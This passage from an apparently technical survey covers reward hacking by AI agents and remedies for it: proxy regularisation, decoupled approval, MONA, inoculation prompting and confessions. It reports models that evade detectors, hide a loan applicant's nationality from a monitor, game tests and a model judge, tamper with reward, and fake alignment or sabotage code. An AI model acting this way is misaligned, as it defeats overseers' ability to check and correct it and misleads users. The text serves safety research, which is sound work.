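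A shortcut that the detector misses earns the full reward of 1, however large λ is. Jiang and colleagues saw this effect when they based the penalty on a detector that used the words in the agent's output. After 240 training steps, the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The agent had mostly changed how it wrote its shortcuts. A detector based on internal states, which was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

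The penalty based on internal states kept working for up to 360 steps when λ was 10, but this doesn't show that internal states are inherently safe to train against. A penalty based on a wider set of features of the final files also held up for 240 steps, so the internal-state penalty may have lasted because its evidence was hard to disguise, not because the evidence came from inside the model. Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade monitors of their internal states. Their own experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model, and they didn't test attacks aimed specifically at the detector.

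## Training agents to achieve the objective and report honestly

A detector-based penalty discourages only the shortcuts that the detector catches, and minimax-regret training works only if the reward is right in unusual cases. Other training methods don't depend on anyone identifying the shortcut. Some keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust, and some remove the incentive to tamper. Others are designed for cases where the agent may still cheat in training, and aim to limit what it learns from cheating or to get an honest account of it afterwards.

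### Staying close to known behaviour

Suppose the shop already has a slow but honest refund agent. "Tickets resolved" is a good proxy for that agent because the agent resolves tickets by paying people. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting agent of this kind, called the *base policy*. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is some r greater than zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations the base policy never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

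Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy was hackable if it ranked even one pair of policies wrongly. The newer definition has a more practical threshold, because an agent that falls below it leaves the shop worse off than if the shop had kept the old agent.

One of the test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true reward is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The self-driving cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp, which let the motorway traffic speed up while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

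Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so a penalty for visiting states that are rare under the base policy would discourage this. The usual penalty in language model training instead compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, and small differences can add up. Suppose the base policy has a 0.1% chance per step of taking an irreversible wrong turn, and the new policy has a 1% chance. The difference is less than one percentage point per step, but after 100 steps the new policy has a 63% chance of having taken the turn, compared with 10% for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy still drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

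They therefore penalise changes in visit counts, and prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (A − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here A is the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared change in the pair's share of visits divided by its share under the base policy. Raising a share from 1% to 11% adds 1 to the total, and raising it from 0.1% to 10.1% adds 10. The KL divergence penalizes these increases much less, with terms of 0.26 and 0.47.

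With r = 0.8, A = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the one it replaced. At least when both rewards have finite variance, a policy also can't gain an enormous proxy reward at a small χ², which closes a loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in KL penalties.

In training, the agent maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The table shows the true reward in four environments, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

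| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the penalty on visit counts beat the base policy in every environment. It closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward for glucose, but only 11% for the pandemic. These figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Choosing that strength required knowing the true reward, so a developer who doesn't know it should expect smaller gains.

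For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and only the choice of divergence matters. In this setting, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The case for basing the penalty on visit counts is stronger for agents that work over many steps.

The method fails if the base policy is bad. If the shop's old agent closes unpaid tickets during outages, a new agent kept close to it will tend to do the same. The penalty also discourages good methods that the old agent never used.

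Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy against the worst of them. Their bound is slightly tighter, at 0.20 instead of 0.19 in the example, but it is above zero in exactly the same cases. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, which is partly expected because they optimise for the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative.

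### Making tampering unprofitable

An agent that can change its own scoring has an incentive to do so even if the scoring is otherwise good. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robot on a grid that can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The designers want only the diamond there, but the scoring program mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for the diamond. The robot can flip either number by stepping on a tile, and a user on the grid corrects both numbers if the robot passes. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both numbers to +1 and pushes all three objects into the goal area, for a score of 3.

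In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the robot predicts each plan's outcome and scores it with its current program. That program scores all three objects in the goal area at 2 − 1 = 1, and the rocks alone at 2. The robot therefore has no reason to flip the diamond's number, because the change wouldn't affect the score it uses to choose a plan.

The agent still collects rocks, so the designers also need it to accept correction, and whether it does depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a corrected program would change its later actions, it avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current program will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the user then corrects the agent on its way, and it collects the diamond. But the agent also has no reason to look for the user, so whether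 it is corrected depends on where the user stands.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that treat a correction as evidence about what the designers want. A robot designed this way would go to the user as soon as possible if it trusted the correction. It might also have an incentive to interrogate the user, which the designers may not want.

All of this protects the scoring program but not its inputs. A robot can make a rock look like a diamond without touching the program, so that problem needs a separate remedy. The method also assumes an agent that chooses between predicted futures. Many language models are instead trained with policy gradients, which reinforce whatever behavior earned a high recorded score, including editing the scoring program.

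*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy for agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose a supervisor now scores the robot's actions with their long-term effects in mind, giving 1 for pushing the diamond and 0 for stepping on a tile. Stepping on the tile also adds 10 to whatever score the program records at that moment. The recorded scores would be 1 for the diamond and 10 for the tile, so ordinary training would reinforce stepping on the tile.

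With *decoupled approval*, the policy picks two actions independently. The robot carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Supervisor's score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push diamond | Push diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Push diamond | Step on tile | 0 | 0 |
| Step on tile | Push diamond | 1 | 11 |
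| Step on tile | Step on tile | 0 | 10 |

If both actions are equally likely, the recorded score averages 6 for questions about the diamond and 5 for questions about the tile. The bonus raises both averages equally, so training still favours the diamond.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The agents in the table used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

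| Training | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reward the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

A policy-gradient version did better still, tampering in 18% of episodes without decoupling and 6% with it. Judging by the last row of the table, agents probably bump into the blocks by accident in about 6% of episodes. The detector had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but the agent in the table learned to avoid setting it off by moving the blocks a little at a time.

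The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network that had already learned the game very well from the uncorrupted reward. A person would find it harder to score actions without ever seeing their results. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the scores for all questions equally. Suppose the tile raises the score to 10 only for questions about the tile. The averages are then 1 for the diamond and 5 for the tile, and training favours tampering again. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this *self-aggrandizing* and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

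Tampering can also take several steps. Suppose stepping on the tile earns nothing but makes the next push of the diamond worth 11 instead of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the 11 that follows. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each step only on its own reward and an overseer's rating of how useful it looks. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, because the training is short-sighted while the overseer looks ahead. If the overseer gives 0.5 for moving towards the diamond and 0 for stepping on the tile, the robot learns to move towards the diamond. The overseer doesn't have to know what the tile does, as long as they see no good reason to go there.

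Farquhar and colleagues tried this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task, then code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests so simple that poor code could pass them. The model trained with MONA scored lower than this on its own tests but higher on held-out ones.

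In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The correct decision matched nationality in every case and cash flow in 70% of cases. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without knowing nationality, and its decisions hardly changed when the researchers switched the applicant's nationality.

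The overseer must judge each step by how it looks in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, the hidden messages returned. This requirement is awkward because outcome checks are the best defence against ordinary false success. An overseer who approves "send the payment" in advance can't know whether the bank will reject it. Developers can still use an outcome check to decide whether to deploy the agent, but using it to approve earlier steps would restore the agent's incentive to plan for the check.

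MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that is rewarded within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises the tests and returns stored answers. Uesato and colleagues' agents without decoupling, which were also short-sighted, show the same limit. They didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered with those they met on the way to the apples. Combining MONA with decoupled approval might cover more cases, as long as no action is self-aggrandizing.

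This training also limits an agent's ability, because the agent is unlikely to learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, such as move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

### Changing what the agent learns from cheating

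If some cheating gets through anyway, it may affect how the model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from the company's own production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that had little to do with passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

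Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and can then do the same with other evaluators. Alternatively, it may learn to disregard instructions. If the prompt asks for working code and a hack earns the reward, training reinforces doing something other than what the developers asked for.

*Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, or even asks for it, so a model that hacks is following its instructions. After training, the developers go back to ordinary prompts. Anthropic found that this prevented the wider misbehaviour even when the model learned to hack. Preventing the hacking also worked, as did more varied safety training.

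Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the technique also reduces the hacking itself. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the visible test. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to do the same. They then added an instruction to each training prompt, such as one to write code that passes the visible test and fails on anything else. When tested without the instruction, the resulting model hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than the one trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained no correct solutions. They suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples.

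The content of the instruction matters. Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions, and these worked much worse. If the model were only connecting hacking with an unusual sentence in training and stopping when that sentence disappeared, any unusual sentence should have worked about as well. But the result doesn't rule out that the model still has the habit and shows it only with certain prompts.

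Inoculation would suit a case like Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning set, where they had to identify each hack to remove it, because it only requires developers to suspect what kind of hack is there. When Wichers and colleagues used inoculation instructions on clean data, they found no significant loss of task performance, although the model followed other instructions less well in one of two tests.

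Small changes in wording can affect how well an instruction works. In a maths task where the model learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." Instructions that strongly provoke the bad behaviour before training usually work best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined. In the fifth case, the Qwen model, none of the instructions provoked any hacking, so this rule couldn't be used to choose among them.

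These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a prompt that asks for hacks is likely to produce more of them. Wichers and colleagues propose collecting the attempts with an ordinary prompt and adding the request for hacks only when updating the model. The reward still favours hacks, however. A refund agent that has learned to close unpaid tickets under a permissive prompt may be no threat to the shop's other systems, but it hasn't practised issuing refunds during an outage.

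The wider misbehaviour may also remain but be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies, a model can still misbehave when the context contains certain triggers, and that an inoculated version of GPT-4.1 was still misaligned under some system prompts. An evaluation that uses only the ordinary prompt would miss this, so developers who use inoculation should also test with prompts that resemble the training prompts.

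### When admitting failure pays

None of these methods directly rewards an agent for saying that it has failed. Suppose the refund agent has failed to pay a customer and is about to write its final report. An honest admission earns 0. A claim of success earns 1 if nobody checks it, and costs a penalty P if somebody does. If the chance of a check is *q*, and checks are always right, the false claim earns on average

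(1 − *q*) − *q*P = 1 − *q*(1 + P)

| Penalty for a false claim | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% | Admitting is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | never |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | *q* > 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.50 | *q* > 20% |
| 19 | 0 | −3.00 | −9.00 | *q* > 5% |

The first row describes training in which a failed check earns nothing. An agent that failed the task then never does better by admitting it than by claiming success, even if someone checks every report. Developers can change this by checking more often or by making the penalty larger. If the checker makes mistakes, large penalties also fall on agents that did the work and said so.

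Developers could also give partial credit for admitting failure. If an admission earns H, admitting is better when *q* exceeds (1 − H)/(1 + P), which is a lower threshold. But this also narrows the gap between the rewards for success and admission, so the agent has less reason to try. If an honest agent has a 50% chance of completing a difficult refund, attempting it raises the agent's expected reward by 0.5 when an admission earns 0, but by only 0.05 when an admission earns 0.9.

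### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that rewards honest reporting separately from the answer. Joglekar and colleagues let the model finish its answer, then ask it for a *confession*, an account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. They reward the confession only for honesty, and what the model admits doesn't affect the reward for the answer. An agent that closed an unpaid ticket keeps the point it got for closing it and can earn another by admitting what it did.

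Suppose an honest confession earns a reward of 1, while a false denial earns 0 if a judge catches it, which happens with probability *q*, and 1 otherwise. The denial earns 1 − *q* on average, so confessing is better whenever *q* is above zero, even without an added penalty. If the judge also wrongly rejects a share *f* of honest confessions, confessing is better only when *q* exceeds *f*. The advantage is small if the judge rarely catches false denials, and it disappears if developers start using confessions to reduce the reward for the answer.

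Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations unlike its training, including ones that encouraged reward hacking and making up facts. When the model lied or left out a failing in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the rate of missed misbehaviour as low. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the benefit may come from asking a separate question. Ghosh's experiment supports this, since the Claude models named their special case in every report once someone asked for one.

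A confession helps only if somebody reads it. The customer still receives the message "Your refund is on its way" unless the shop has software that acts on the confession before the message goes out. The training also gives the agent no reason to stop closing tickets when the refund hasn't been paid.

*Split Personality Training* objects that confession training changes the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. It instead proposes putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters, which developers switch off while the model does its task and switch on for the review. Training the reporter then can neither damage nor improve the agent's work, so an agent that misleads customers will keep doing so until the reporter catches it.

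### The risk of training on a judge

In large-scale training, another model usually judges whether a confession is honest, so the agent could learn to write what the judge finds convincing. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a clear case of this in a related kind of training. The team built a language model that simulates environments such as a computer terminal or a website, so that developers can train agents without running the real environments. Given an agent's command, the simulator predicts what the real system would return. A model judge scored the prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, including factuality and consistency.

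During reinforcement learning, the simulator began to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. They could also mislead an agent trained in the simulator, because the agent would read that an operation had succeeded when the real system would have returned something else.

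The Qwen Team made three changes. They marked off the predicted output so that the judge saw only the prediction and not the simulator's reasoning. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so that praise could not raise the score in those cases. They added a program that checked some predictions and gave either full marks or none. They don't report how much each change helped.

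The program may have been too weak to do this alone, because the judge's score counted nine times as much. Each score has a maximum of 25. Suppose the assurances raise the judge's average rating from 3 to 4, which raises its total from 15 to 20, but make the program reject an otherwise correct output. If the weights apply to each prediction, the simulator gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the judge and loses 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 from the program, so the assurances still raise its combined score by 2. The exact-match rule is a stronger defence, but it works only where there is a single right output. For confessions, the nearest equivalent is to give the judge the full trajectory and have it check each statement against the log, as FaithDetector does with work reports.
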